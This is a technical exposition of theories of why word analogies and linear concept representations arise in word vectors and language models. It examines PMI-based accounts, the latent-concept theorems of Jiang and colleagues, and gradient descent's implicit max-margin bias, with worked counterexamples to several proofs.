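Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney proposed in 2017 that word vectors add up because one word can paraphrase several others, as "king" roughly paraphrases "man" and "royal" together. According to Allen and Hospedales, the 2017 proof assumes that all words are equally frequent. Real word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. The proof also assumes that three or more words never occur together and that word2vec learns conditional probabilities, which negative sampling prevents.

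Allen and Hospedales keep the idea and drop these assumptions. They say that "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have nearly the same distribution as the words around "man" and "royal" when both are present. For every neighbour b, an exact identity then holds:

PMI(king, b) = PMI(man, b) + PMI(royal, b) + ρ + σ − τ.

The paraphrase error ρ is ln [p(b|king) / p(b|man, royal)]. The term σ measures how far "man" and "royal" are from being independent when b is nearby, and τ measures how far they are from being independent overall. For the analogy, {queen, man} has to paraphrase {king, woman}. Each set has its own dependence terms, which can offset those of the other set. The shift ln k cancels because both sets contain two words.

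This account requires the step from PMI values to low-dimensional vectors to approximately preserve sums, which Allen and Hospedales assume for word2vec but do not prove. It does not require isotropy or uniform frequencies. On a small Wikipedia corpus, they computed the error terms for king − man + woman and found that "queen" had the smallest total.

The account remains contested, and a reply from 2021 has the title *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. One limitation is visible in the algebra. For the royal analogy, the error terms must add up to

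PMI(queen, b) + PMI(man, b) − PMI(king, b) − PMI(woman, b),

and this equals the logarithm of p(b|queen)p(b|man) / (p(b|king)p(b|woman)), which is exactly the amount by which the ratio condition fails. The probabilities of three words occurring together have cancelled out. Paraphrasing offers an interpretation of why the failure might be small, but the geometry depends on the same ratios as before.

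Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), instead state their conditions in terms of "co-occurrence shifted PMI", a variant of PMI adjusted for how often two words occur together. Allen and Hospedales object that one of the paper's lemmas relies only on opposite sides having equal length to show that a figure is a parallelogram. In a plane, the figure could also be a crossed quadrilateral. In three or more dimensions it need not be flat, since folding a paper parallelogram along its diagonal keeps the sides' lengths but not their directions. A later version of the paper explicitly states some assumptions the proofs require.

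### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues try to derive the ratio condition from simpler assumptions. In their model, each word is a list of d binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the rest. The co-occurrence ratio M(a, b) = p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b)) is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the symmetric case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, an attribute of strength s (between 0 and 1) contributes a factor of 1 + s if the two words share its value and 1 − s if they do not.

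Two words that differ only in gender have identical factors for every other attribute. Those factors cancel in p(b|king)/p(b|queen), so the ratio condition holds exactly.

Taking the logarithm of M gives the PMI and turns the product into a sum, with one term for each attribute that depends only on that attribute's value in the two words. The PMI table has rank at most d + 1, with one dimension for each attribute and one for a constant, like the three dimensions in the royal example. The word vectors are linear functions of the attributes plus a constant, and all analogies hold exactly, whatever the strengths.

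Factorising M itself instead gives eigenvectors that include products of attributes, such as gender times royalty. If masculine and royal are coded as +1 and their opposites as −1, this product is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man". On that coordinate, the step from "queen" to "king" is +2, but the step from "woman" to "man" is −2. Analogies hold well only if the vectors leave such coordinates out, which requires the attributes to be weak and similar in strength and the vectors to have few dimensions.

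Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia, using the 10,000-word vocabulary and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from ln M solved more analogies than vectors built from M, and the accuracy of the ln M vectors levelled off as dimensions were added, just as it had in the simulations.

They also damaged the model in several ways:

- **Noise.** Random errors in the entries of the PMI table did little harm until the vectors had enough dimensions to start fitting the noise.
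- **Missing words.** In a simulation with 12 attributes, they kept 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Analogies still worked very well, although more than 97% of the table was gone.
- **Missing pairs.** Earlier work had found that the gender analogy survives the removal of all text in which pairs such as "king" and "queen" occur together. Blanking those entries in the model, and in the Wikipedia table, also did little damage.

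The last result is easy to understand in the model. With eight attributes, the table has 65,536 entries, and only 256 belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The rest, such as the entry for "king" and "actress", still carry the gender pattern.

The result depends mainly on the independence assumption. Random noise departs from it only mildly because the errors do not line up. If royalty systematically changed how gender affects a word's neighbours, the PMI table would contain product terms like those that spoil M. Words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in hierarchies fall outside the model, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge.

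### From neighbouring words to whole contexts

The argument from ratios also applies to language models, with unembeddings replacing the central-word vectors and context embeddings replacing the neighbour vectors. The logarithm still appears because the softmax makes dot products correspond to log-probabilities. Levy and Goldberg found an intermediate case in noise-contrastive estimation, another way to train word vectors, which factorises a shifted table of ln p(a|b) rather than PMI.

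That change matters when words differ in frequency, because PMI divides out p(a) but a next-token probability includes it. Suppose that "king" is three times as common as "queen", that "man" is twice as common as "woman", and that context shifts the log-odds of each pair by the same amount. The two log-odds then differ by ln 1.5 in every context. The difference vectors g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) cannot be exactly parallel, because they must differ by a vector whose dot product with every context embedding is ln 1.5. They match only after one removes this component, which comes from the words' frequencies.

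Word-vector models and language models differ more in how they treat context. In a word-vector model, the context is a neighbouring word from a fixed list. Each word on the list has its own freely adjustable vector, and a researcher can count its co-occurrences. A language model's context can have any length, and most long contexts occur only once, so there is no table of reliable counts to factorise. The network has to compute f(x) with the same parameters for every context, including those it has never seen. The random-walk model avoids this difficulty because its discourse vector moves independently of the words already written, whereas f(x) depends on exactly those words. In their latent conditional model, Jiang and colleagues replace neighbours with contexts, which lets them restate the ratio condition for next-token prediction.

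## A latent-concept model and linearity from matched log-odds

Long contexts lack reliable counts, so the latent conditional model of Jiang and colleagues groups contexts by the concepts they determine. Contexts that determine the same concepts and give them the same values get the same predictions, which leaves a finite number of cases.

### Contexts and tokens as lists of concept values

The model starts from m binary concepts C1, …, Cm. A list of their values, such as (1, 0, 1), is written c, and its probability is p(c). The concepts can depend on one another. Their distribution is a Markov random field, which means that the concepts are nodes in a graph and each one is independent of the rest given the values of its neighbours. For example, suppose edges connect royalty to gender and to wealth, but no edge connects gender to wealth. Once we know whether a person is royal, learning their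 wealth doesn't help us predict their gender. If the graph has no edges, all the concepts are independent.

Each list c has its own token, so the token reveals the value of every concept. Jiang and colleagues call this the injectivity assumption.

A context x may determine only some of the concepts. A concept is a core concept of x if it has the same value in every list c that could have produced x, meaning every c with P(x|c) > 0. We can then describe x by a list d that gives the value of each core concept and marks each of the others with ⋄, read "unknown".

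Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and three concepts. The context fixes the first two, which we can take to be royalty and language, and leaves the third, gender, open, so its list is d = (1, 1, ⋄). The next token has to be "king" or "queen", and the distribution of the concepts determines how likely each one is.

The last ingredient is a modelling choice: only the core concepts affect the prediction. If y is the token for the list c, then

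p(y|x) = p(c|x) = p(c | core concepts of x).

If 30% of the royal English lists are female, then after this context "queen" has probability 0.3, "king" has 0.7, and every other token has exactly 0.

This choice excludes the ordinary case where a context makes one value of a concept more likely without settling it. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)p(c), so the formula holds only if P(x|c) is the same for all lists that agree with the core concepts. Consider "The ruler of the kingdom stroked a long beard and was a". A few queens might have beards, so gender is not a core concept here, and the model still gives "queen" a probability of 0.3, much higher than a good language model would.

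Since a prediction depends on x only through d and on y only through c, we can write the context vector as f(d) and the token vector as g(c). Jiang and colleagues treat f and g as lookup tables, with a freely adjustable vector for each entry. Three concepts give 27 context entries and 8 token entries, and ten concepts give 59,049 and 1,024. This leaves out the network that computes f(x) from the words of x, so the argument does not depend on the architecture. Unless they say otherwise, Jiang and colleagues also assume that the training data contain every entry.

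### Theorem 3 and its proof

Let i be one concept, such as gender, with 1 for female and 0 for male. Let Δ(c) be the difference vector g(c with gender set to 1) − g(c with gender set to 0), and let L be the overall log-odds of the concept, ln [P(Ci = 1) / P(Ci = 0)].

Theorem 3 assumes that the trained model's probabilities, written p̂, satisfy

ln [p̂(c with gender set to 1 | d) / p̂(c with gender set to 0 | d)] = L

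for every list c and every context d that leaves gender unknown. In all such contexts, the model must favour "queen" over "king" exactly as strongly as it favours "woman" over "man", and exactly as strongly as feminine words outnumber masculine ones overall.

Let S be the span of the embeddings f(d) of all contexts d that leave gender unknown. According to the theorem, the projections of the difference vectors Δ(c) onto S are all parallel. The theorem does not constrain the part of each Δ(c) perpendicular to S, which the projection discards.

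The projection is needed because some contexts fix gender. After a context that fixes it as female, "king" has a true probability of zero, so the true log-odds of "queen" against "king" are infinite, and no finite vectors can reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues therefore make no claim here about the components of the difference vectors outside S.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By the log-odds identity, the assumption says that f(d)·Δ(c) = L for every c and every d that leaves gender unknown.
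2. Choose perpendicular unit vectors u1, …, uk that span S. Since the embeddings f(d) also span S, each uj is a weighted sum of them, with weights ajd. These weights depend on the context embeddings and not on c.
3. The component of Δ(c) along uj is the weighted sum of the numbers f(d)·Δ(c). All of these numbers equal L, so the component is L times the sum of the weights ajd over d.
4. Adding up the components gives the projection of Δ(c) as L·v, where v is the sum of the vectors uj, each multiplied by its total weight. The list c does not appear in v, so every difference vector has a projection along v.

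The theorem states only that the projections are parallel, but Step 4 proves that they are identical, because neither L nor v depends on c. The argument behind Marconato and colleagues' lemma gives the same result more quickly, with β = 1 and using only the contexts that leave gender unknown.

### Independent concepts and what the projection keeps

Jiang and colleagues give jointly independent concepts as the main case in which log-odds match. In an invented example, the concepts female (C1) and royal (C2) are independent, with P(C1 = 1) = 0.8 and P(C2 = 1) = 0.6. Multiplying gives probabilities of 0.48 for "queen", 0.12 for "king", 0.32 for "woman" and 0.08 for "man". The odds of the feminine word are 0.48/0.12 = 4 among royal words and 0.32/0.08 = 4 among non-royal words. The log-odds of C1 are therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever the value of C2.

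A model with three coordinates can learn this text almost perfectly. Let

f(d) = (1, s1, s2) and g(c) = (ln p(c), 4.5c1, 4.5c2),

where each s is 4.5 if the context fixes the concept at 1, −4.5 if it fixes the concept at 0, and 0 if it leaves the concept unknown. When nothing is fixed, the score of each token is ln p(c), so the probabilities are exact. Fixing a concept changes the relevant log-odds by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, which pushes the probability of contradictory words down to roughly one in a hundred million.

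In this model, both gender differences are (1.39, 4.5, 0). The contexts that leave gender unknown all have a second coordinate of 0, so S consists of the vectors whose second coordinate is 0. Each difference therefore projects onto S as (1.39, 0, 0).

The discarded coordinate is the one that detects gender, since it is positive for contexts that fix gender as female and negative for those that fix it as male. The surviving coordinate is 1 for every context and records only that feminine words are four times as common as masculine ones. The general theorem has the same limitation, although Jiang and colleagues do not point it out. Every context that leaves gender unknown has the same dot product, L, with the projected difference, so the projected difference cannot distinguish between these contexts. In the explanation from co-occurrence, differences in word frequency added an unwanted component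 to the difference vectors, and Theorem 3 establishes agreement on a component of that kind.

If the odds are even, so that P(C1 = 1) = 0.5, then L = ln 1 = 0 and the projection of every difference vector is the zero vector. In the three-coordinate model, both gender differences become (0, 4.5, 0), so they share a direction, but it lies entirely outside S. The theorem remains true because zero vectors count as parallel by convention, but it no longer implies anything about a direction. Zero vectors also don't satisfy the definition of a linearly encoded representation, which requires a positive multiple of a unit vector.

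### Correlated concepts and Theorem 10

Now suppose that female and royal tend to go together:

| | Royal | Not royal |
|---|---|---|
| Female | queen, 0.4 | woman, 0.1 |
| Male | king, 0.1 | man, 0.4 |

The log-odds of the feminine word are ln 4 among royal words and −ln 4 among the others. The two concepts are still causally separable, since all four words exist, but they are no longer statistically independent. Overall, half the words are feminine, so L = 0. Theorem 3 would require even odds for both pairs in the context that fixes nothing, but an accurate model gives 4 to 1 for one pair and 1 to 4 for the other.

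This example also rules out an exact gender direction in the full space for any model that predicts accurately in the context where nothing is fixed, a consequence Jiang and colleagues do not discuss. If the differences between "queen" and "king" and between "woman" and "man" were both positive multiples of one vector u, the dot product of u with that context's embedding would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second.

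Approximate alignment is still possible. The formulas for the three-coordinate model work for any p(c), and here they give gender differences of (1.39, 4.5, 0) and (−1.39, 4.5, 0). The cosine between them is 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees, and replacing the 4.5s with a larger number would bring it closer to 1. The shared part of the two vectors comes from contexts that fix gender and so give one member of each pair zero probability. Jiang and colleagues' later argument about gradient descent relies on zero probabilities of this kind.

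Theorem 10 gives a weaker result for correlated concepts in general. It covers contexts that leave concept i unknown but fix all its neighbours in the graph. Let σ be the neighbours' values and Lσ the log-odds of Ci = 1 given those values. If the model's log-odds equal Lσ in each such context, for every list c, then the difference vectors, projected onto the span of these contexts' embeddings, lie in a subspace of dimension at most 2ⁿ, where n is the number of neighbours.

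The proof follows that of Theorem 3 up to step 3, where the constant L becomes Lσ, which varies with the context. Grouping the contexts by σ gives the projection of Δ(c) as a sum of terms Lσvσ, with one fixed vector vσ for each of the 2ⁿ settings of the neighbours. The projections lie in the span of these vectors. With no neighbours, there is one vector, and the result reduces to Theorem 3.

The bound's strength depends on the graph. If there are ten concepts and gender has one neighbour, the projections of all 512 difference vectors lie in a single plane, which is a strong restriction. In the two-concept example, the bound restricts nothing, because there are only two difference vectors and any two vectors lie in a plane. With 12 neighbours, the bound is 4,096, which is the full dimension of the smaller LLaMA-2 model. Jiang and colleagues connect the theorem to truthfulness, which Li and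 colleagues reported in 2023 to have a low-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction.

The proof again shows more than the theorem claims. The sum of the terms Lσvσ does not contain c, so under the stated assumption all the projected differences are identical and span at most one dimension. This result seems too strong for correlated concepts. It follows from an assumption that requires more than accurate prediction can provide.

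### Words that contradict the context

To see this, return to the independent example and list the true probabilities in the three contexts that leave gender unknown.

| Context | queen | king | woman | man | queen against king | woman against man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty unknown | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 | ln 4 | ln 4 |
| Royal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | ln 4 | undefined |
| Not royal | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | undefined | ln 4 |

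Theorem 3 assumes matched log-odds for every list in every context that leaves gender unknown. Jiang and colleagues argue that this assumption holds when the concepts are independent, because the true distribution is then a product. Their argument works only when the context is compatible with the pair's other concepts. In a royal context that leaves gender unknown, for example, "woman" and "man" both have a true probability of zero, so there is no true ratio for the model to match. The theorem is still valid because it starts from the model's own probabilities, which are never exactly zero, but independence does not guarantee that its condition holds.

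Two models show that the gap matters. Give each model a separate coordinate for every context, so that f(d) is 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and let g(y) list the logarithms of the token's probabilities in all the contexts. Projecting onto S then keeps the three coordinates that correspond to the rows of the table. Both models predict the non-zero entries almost exactly, and in the lower two rows both give the impossible pair a total probability of one in a million. They differ in how they divide it:

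- Model A makes the feminine word four times as likely as the masculine one. Both projected differences are (1.39, 1.39, 1.39).
- Model B makes the masculine word four times as likely. The projected differences are (1.39, 1.39, −1.39) for "queen" minus "king" and (1.39, −1.39, 1.39) for "woman" minus "man".

In Model A the projected differences are identical, which matches the theorem. In Model B they are about 109 degrees apart (cosine −1/3). The two models have exactly the same loss because the loss depends only on the probabilities of tokens that occur, and these words never occur in these contexts. Independent concepts and near-perfect predictions are therefore not enough to make the projected differences parallel.

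The three-coordinate model avoids the problem because its embeddings are more constrained. The embedding of the non-royal context is twice that of the context with royalty unknown, minus that of the royal context. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" in the non-royal context must then be 2 ln 4 − ln 4 = ln 4, even though both words are impossible there. A shortage of dimensions, or some regularity in how the network builds context embeddings, could thus determine log-odds that accurate prediction does not. But this would be an additional assumption about f, which Theorem 3 does not make.

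More concepts make the undefined cases more common. With ten concepts, 19,683 kinds of context leave gender unknown. Only 512 of them (2.6%) are compatible with a given list of values for the other nine concepts, because each of those concepts must either be unknown or match the list. Two lists that differ in all nine values are both compatible with just one context, the one that fixes no concept. That context's embedding is the only direction along which accurate prediction requires their difference vectors to match.

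The difficulty is worse for Theorem 10 because its contexts fix every neighbour, so two lists that differ in a neighbour are never compatible with the same context. In the correlated example, the assumption requires the log-odds of "woman" against "man" to be ln 4 in royal contexts, where neither word can occur. This is why all the projections came out identical.

A weaker version of the assumption makes the bound meaningful again. It requires the log-odds to equal Lσ only when the list's own neighbour values are σ. If we also project each difference vector onto the span of the contexts with those values, the same proof gives one projected vector for each σ, or up to 2ⁿ vectors. Gender could then have one direction among royal words and another among the rest, as one would expect if royalty changes what gender predicts. This is only a partial fix, because the weaker assumption still covers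 contexts that contradict the list on concepts other than the neighbours.

Words are rarely strictly impossible in real text, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Suppose the next word in royal contexts is "woman" or "man" only once in a million times, in a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio is well defined, but reversing it would raise a model's average loss in those contexts by less than 0.000001, so training does little to correct the error.

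### One token for every combination

Jiang and colleagues say they assume injectivity for simplicity. This assumption guarantees that every combination of the other concepts has a pair of tokens that differ only in gender, and the theorems compare those pairs.

It also limits the number of concepts, because m concepts need 2ᵐ tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 has room for only 14, since a fifteenth would require 32,768. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) has the same limit, because its later model of fact recall also has exactly one token for each list of concept values. In that model, a context such as "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris" because its words share hidden concepts with the answer.

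Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real vocabularies lack tokens for some combinations of concept values, but injectivity also fails in other ways. Synonyms such as "big" and "large" would have to differ in some concept, because each combination has only one token. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons. Different combinations can lead to the same text, as when positive sentiment and excitement together produce "This is amazing!" Some concepts, such as a speaker's intent, may also not show in the text at all.

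Words with several senses can break matched log-odds. Suppose female monarchs are always four times as likely as male ones, but "queen" can also mean a bee. In a context that leaves the subject open, let the probabilities be 0.4 for a female monarch, 0.1 for a male one and 0.1 for a queen bee. The odds of "queen" against "king" are then 5 to 1. Once the context rules out insects, they fall to 4 to 1. The odds of "woman" against "man" need not change, so the two pairs can stop matching even though the odds of a female monarch against a male one are the same in both contexts.

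Liu and colleagues replace injectivity with a measure of how far it fails. Let c* be the most probable list of concept values given both the context and the next token. Their error is

ε = 1 − p(c*|x, y).

ε is zero when the text reveals every concept, and grows as the text becomes more ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues' assumption is stricter than ε = 0, because it requires the next token to reveal every concept without the context. Liu and colleagues also allow concepts with more than two values.

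Jiang and colleagues first say that one can reasonably expect matched log-odds in a well-trained model, but they later call it "stringent" to require them under every possible conditioning. They also find linear representations in simulations where they generate the dependencies between concepts at random, so matched log-odds cannot be the only cause. They therefore ask which vectors gradient descent selects when it pushes the probability of impossible words towards zero.

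## How gradient descent makes concept differences parallel

Jiang and colleagues' second argument starts from the contexts that fix gender, which Theorem 3 sets aside. A model can keep lowering its loss on these contexts by lengthening its vectors, and gradient descent lengthens the vectors in a particular direction.

### Zero probabilities as a classification task

Consider two contexts. One fixes gender as female, the other fixes it as male, and both leave every other concept unknown. Write w1 for the embedding of the female context, w0 for that of the male context, and Δ for the difference vector g("queen") − g("king"). By the log-odds identity, the model's odds of "king" against "queen" in the female context are exp(−w1·Δ). Its odds of "queen" against "king" in the male context are exp(w0·Δ). Both should be zero, so for this pair of words Jiang and colleagues study the loss

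L(Δ) = exp(−w1·Δ) + exp(w0·Δ).

This is a binary classification task with two data points. The vector Δ classifies both correctly when its dot product is positive with w1 and negative with w0. Both terms of the loss are then below 1, so doubling the length of Δ squares them and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero only as Δ grows without limit, so no finite Δ minimizes it.

Many directions of Δ can classify both points correctly. If w1 = (2, 0) and w0 = (0, 1), for example, any Δ with a positive first coordinate and a negative second coordinate works, and these directions cover a quarter of the plane. The loss goes to zero as Δ grows along any of them, so the training algorithm must determine which direction Δ takes, through what is called its implicit bias.

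### The max-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent chooses in tasks of this kind. Let x1, …, xN be the data points, with signs flipped where necessary so that a correct weight vector w has w·xn > 0 for every n. Assume that at least one such vector exists and that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. Then from any starting point, and with a small enough fixed step size, the weight vector after t steps is

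w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·xn ≥ 1 for every n. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The first term eventually dominates, so w(t) turns towards ŵ, which is the max-margin direction.

The nearest points determine the outcome because of the exponential. A point with w·x = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as an equally long one with w·x = 20. As w grows, almost all further movement comes from the points with the smallest dot products, so w becomes a positive combination of them. Any such combination that satisfies the constraints is the shortest vector that satisfies them.

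The direction converges much more slowly than the loss. Over t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction.

### Every word pair faces the same two points

Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues extends this result to all word pairs at once. The context embeddings w1 and w0 stay fixed while gradient descent trains the unembeddings on the sum of the losses L(Δ(c)), with one term for each pair that differs only in gender. Under the theorem, the cosine between any two difference vectors tends to 1.

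Each Δ(c) occurs only in its own part of the sum, so gradient descent solves a separate task for each pair. All these tasks have the same two data points, w1 and −w0. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, every difference vector therefore turns towards the same direction, the unique max-margin direction of those two points. The proof does not use the probabilities of the concepts, so gender and royalty can be strongly correlated, and the log-odds of the two pairs need not match in any other context.

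In the example, the constraints on Δ = (a, b) are 2a ≥ 1 and −b ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets both is (0.5, −1). With very small steps one can solve the whole path. If time means the step size multiplied by the number of steps, then

a(t) = ½ ln(exp(2a(0)) + 4t) and b(t) = −ln(exp(−b(0)) + t).

For large t these are roughly 0.5 ln t + 0.69 and −ln t. They no longer depend on the starting values and have the form ŵ ln t plus a constant.

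Now suppose the space has a third coordinate, in which both context embeddings are 0. The loss doesn't depend on this coordinate of Δ, so gradient descent never changes it. Let the king/queen difference start at (0, 0, 3) and the man/woman difference at (0, 0, −3), so they point in opposite directions.

| Time | Loss for each pair | Cosine between the two differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
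| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.93 |

The 3 and the −3 remain at the end, and the vectors align only because their shared component keeps growing logarithmically with time. Alignment would take even longer for rare words. Scaling down a pair's loss by a factor of 1,000, as a crude allowance for how rarely its words occur, slows its path by the same factor. Two such pairs would reach a cosine of 0.76 at time 1,000,000, while common pairs reach it at time 1,000.

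Theorem 4 assumes only that w1 and w0 differ, which is too weak. Suppose w1 = (2, 0) and w0 = (1, 0). The loss is then exp(−2a) + exp(a), where a is the first coordinate of the concept difference. No value of a makes both terms small, and the minimum loss is 1.89, at a = 0.23. The second coordinate doesn't affect the loss, so it keeps its starting value. Two differences whose second coordinates start at 3 and −3 therefore end up with a cosine of −0.99. The two contexts are separable exactly when neither embedding is the zero vector and neither is a positive multiple of the other. Random starting vectors almost always satisfy this condition, so its omission matters more for stating the theorem correctly than for using it.

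The theorem gives all pairs one direction, but that direction need not match the difference between the two context vectors, w1 − w0. In the first example, w1 − w0 is (2, −1), and its cosine with the theorem's direction, (0.5, −1), is 0.8. If w1 were (10, 0), both directions would change and their cosine would be 0.2. The two directions coincide only if w1 and w0 have the same length. Training with fixed embeddings therefore makes the differences between tokens parallel but does not guarantee a matched representation, which Jiang and colleagues get by training the embeddings too.

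### Training embeddings and unembeddings together

Proposition 11 of Jiang and colleagues shows what accurate prediction alone requires. Suppose every probability the model gives is within ε of the true one. Take a context in two versions, one that fixes gender as female and one that fixes it as male, and a word pair that agrees with the context on everything else. Let p1 be the true probability of the feminine word in the female version and p0 that of the masculine word in the male version, with ε smaller than both. Then

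exp(−Δ·(f(female) − f(male))) < ε² / ((p1 − ε)(p0 − ε)).

The left side is the product of two odds, each of a wrong word against a right one. Each wrong word has a true probability of zero, so the model gives it a probability below ε, and it gives the right word more than p1 − ε or p0 − ε. Jiang and colleagues print the difference between the embeddings as male minus female, but the odds in their proof require the reverse order, which is used here. They also state the bound for all lists and contexts, but it doesn't restrict anything when the context contradicts both words on some other concept, because then neither word is right.

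If p1 and p0 are 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the dot product of the two differences must exceed 12.4. Each tenfold reduction in ε raises this bound by about 4.6. But a large dot product does not require a small angle, since two vectors of length 10 have a dot product of 12.4 when the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.12.

Theorem 12 asks how gradient descent makes such a dot product grow. It takes two vectors u and v, which stand for the context difference and the token difference, and trains both on the loss L = exp(−u·v). With step size η, each step adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

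new (u + v) = (1 + ηL)(u + v),

new (u − v) = (1 − ηL)(u − v).

The theorem assumes that ηL is below 1 at the start. The sum u + v then grows without changing direction, and the difference u − v shrinks. Since u·v equals (|u + v|² − |u − v|²)/4, the dot product rises and the loss falls, so ηL stays below 1 at all later steps.

The sum u + v must also grow without limit. If its length stayed bounded, u·v would be bounded too, L would stay above some positive number, and the sum would grow by at least a fixed percentage at every step, which contradicts the bound. The difference u − v never exceeds its initial length. Since u = ½(u + v) + ½(u − v) and v = ½(u + v) − ½(u − v), both vectors turn towards the sum and their cosine tends to 1. The only exception is when u = −v at the start, because the sum is then zero and stays zero.

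With u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and η = 0.5, the first step gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.90 after the second step. Both vectors approach the direction of (1, 1), which is the sum of the starting vectors. A different start would have produced a different direction, so the theorem predicts that the two sides will align but not which direction they will share.

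Theorem 5 combines the two results. It applies to K word pairs with difference vectors v1, …, vK and two context embeddings, w1 and w0. Gradient descent trains all of these vectors on the sum of the pair losses. At the start, all K + 2 vectors must be orthogonal to one another. The main text states the theorem for vectors of equal length, but the proof only requires equal lengths within each group, the embeddings and the difference vectors. Under these conditions, the cosine between any two difference vectors tends to 1, and so does the cosine between each of them and w1 − w0.

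The starting conditions make the problem symmetric, so the exponentials start equal and stay equal. Every step therefore adds the same vector to every vi. The gaps between these difference vectors stay fixed while the vectors grow without limit, so the vectors become parallel. Let V be the sum of the vi, D = w1 − w0, and ℓ the common value of the exponentials. Each step adds KηℓD to V and 2ηℓV to D. After rescaling V by √2 and D by √K, these are the updates of Theorem 12 with step size √(2K)η, and V aligns with D by the same argument.

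The orthogonality condition requires at least K + 2 dimensions, where K is the number of pairs for each concept. With seven concepts, each has 64 pairs, so the condition requires 66 dimensions. Jiang and colleagues used only seven dimensions for seven concepts in their main simulations, and the differences still became nearly parallel. For that reason they regard the condition as probably unnecessary, and they note that random vectors in high dimensions come close to satisfying it. However, the theorem does not cover the seven-dimensional simulations, because without the symmetry the exponentials take different values and the problem no longer reduces to V and D.

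### Other contexts pull in other directions

Jiang and colleagues say that the loss in these theorems is a part of next-token prediction that they selected. They give two reasons for thinking that this part dominates the geometry. First, the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a loss written in terms of those differences leaves out little. Second, a ratio close to zero needs a large dot product, so the zero probabilities should account for most of the length of the difference vectors.

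A full set of contexts imposes many such constraints, and they can conflict. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts. If a model learns only the predictions that depend on the first concept, its unembeddings form two clusters, one for each value. If it learns those that depend on the first two, the unembeddings cluster by both values, but the two directions become coupled. The step for the second concept then changes with the value of the first, though not with the value of the third. If the first two concepts were gender and royalty, the step from "woman" to "queen" would no longer be parallel to the step from "man" to "king". More kinds of context can separate the directions again, and Jiang and colleagues find that this does not always require a complete set.

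The same change in concept can move two words in perpendicular directions. This happens if four words sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with "queen" at (1, 1, 1), "woman" at (1, −1, −1), "king" at (−1, 1, −1) and "man" at (−1, −1, 1). All four are equally far apart, which suits a model that only has to keep each word away from the other three. The step from "woman" to "queen" is (0, 2, 2), which is perpendicular to the step from "man" to "king", (0, 2, −2).

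A body of theory called neural collapse predicts equal spacing for classifiers that train until the loss is nearly zero, when each input has one correct label and all labels are equally common. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that language models are mostly in a similar position, because a long context rarely occurs twice and so has just one next token in the training data. They trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context had exactly one next token. In the simplest language, each input named a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, along with an identifying number, and the label was the combination of color and shape, such as "red circle". There were eight labels and 800 inputs.

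Early in training, around epoch 30, the similarity between two context embeddings closely followed the number of attributes they shared. When similarity equals that number, the step from blue circle to red circle is parallel to the step from blue square to red square. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the largest models had moved towards equal spacing, in which all labels are equally far apart and those steps are perpendicular. In these experiments the parallel structure was strongest early and faded with further training, whereas under Theorem 4 it becomes perfect only at the end.

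The two results concern different losses, so they don't contradict each other. Theorem 4 covers only contexts that fix one concept, while every context in the experiment fixed the whole label. Together they show that longer training doesn't always make differences more parallel. Zhao and colleagues add that their models were trained on the same examples over many epochs, unlike most language models, and that very short contexts do recur with different next tokens.

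The theorems also assume that f is a lookup table. In a transformer, whose parameters serve every context, a step that improves the prediction after "She ruled" also shifts the embeddings of thousands of other contexts. An embedding then no longer moves by ηLv, so the simple updates behind Theorem 12 don't apply. In a model such as Pythia-1B, the final normalisation also largely sets the length of f(x), so the embeddings cannot grow without limit as Theorem 5 describes. Most of any further growth has to come from the unembeddings and the normalisation's stored weights. In a simplified model by Zhao and colleagues, fixing the embeddings' length led to equal spacing. Without this constraint, the model converged to the geometry of shared attributes.

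### Training that stops and weights that decay

Gradient descent reaches the limits above only at infinite time. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that with a fixed step size, no rate better than 1/ln t is possible. For linear models with the exponential loss, enlarging the steps as the gradients vanish improves the rate to (ln t)/√t. Reaching the limit may not be desirable, however. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) finds that, with noisy data and more parameters than examples, gradient descent yields well-calibrated probabilities if it stops at a suitable time, but poorly calibrated ones in the limit.

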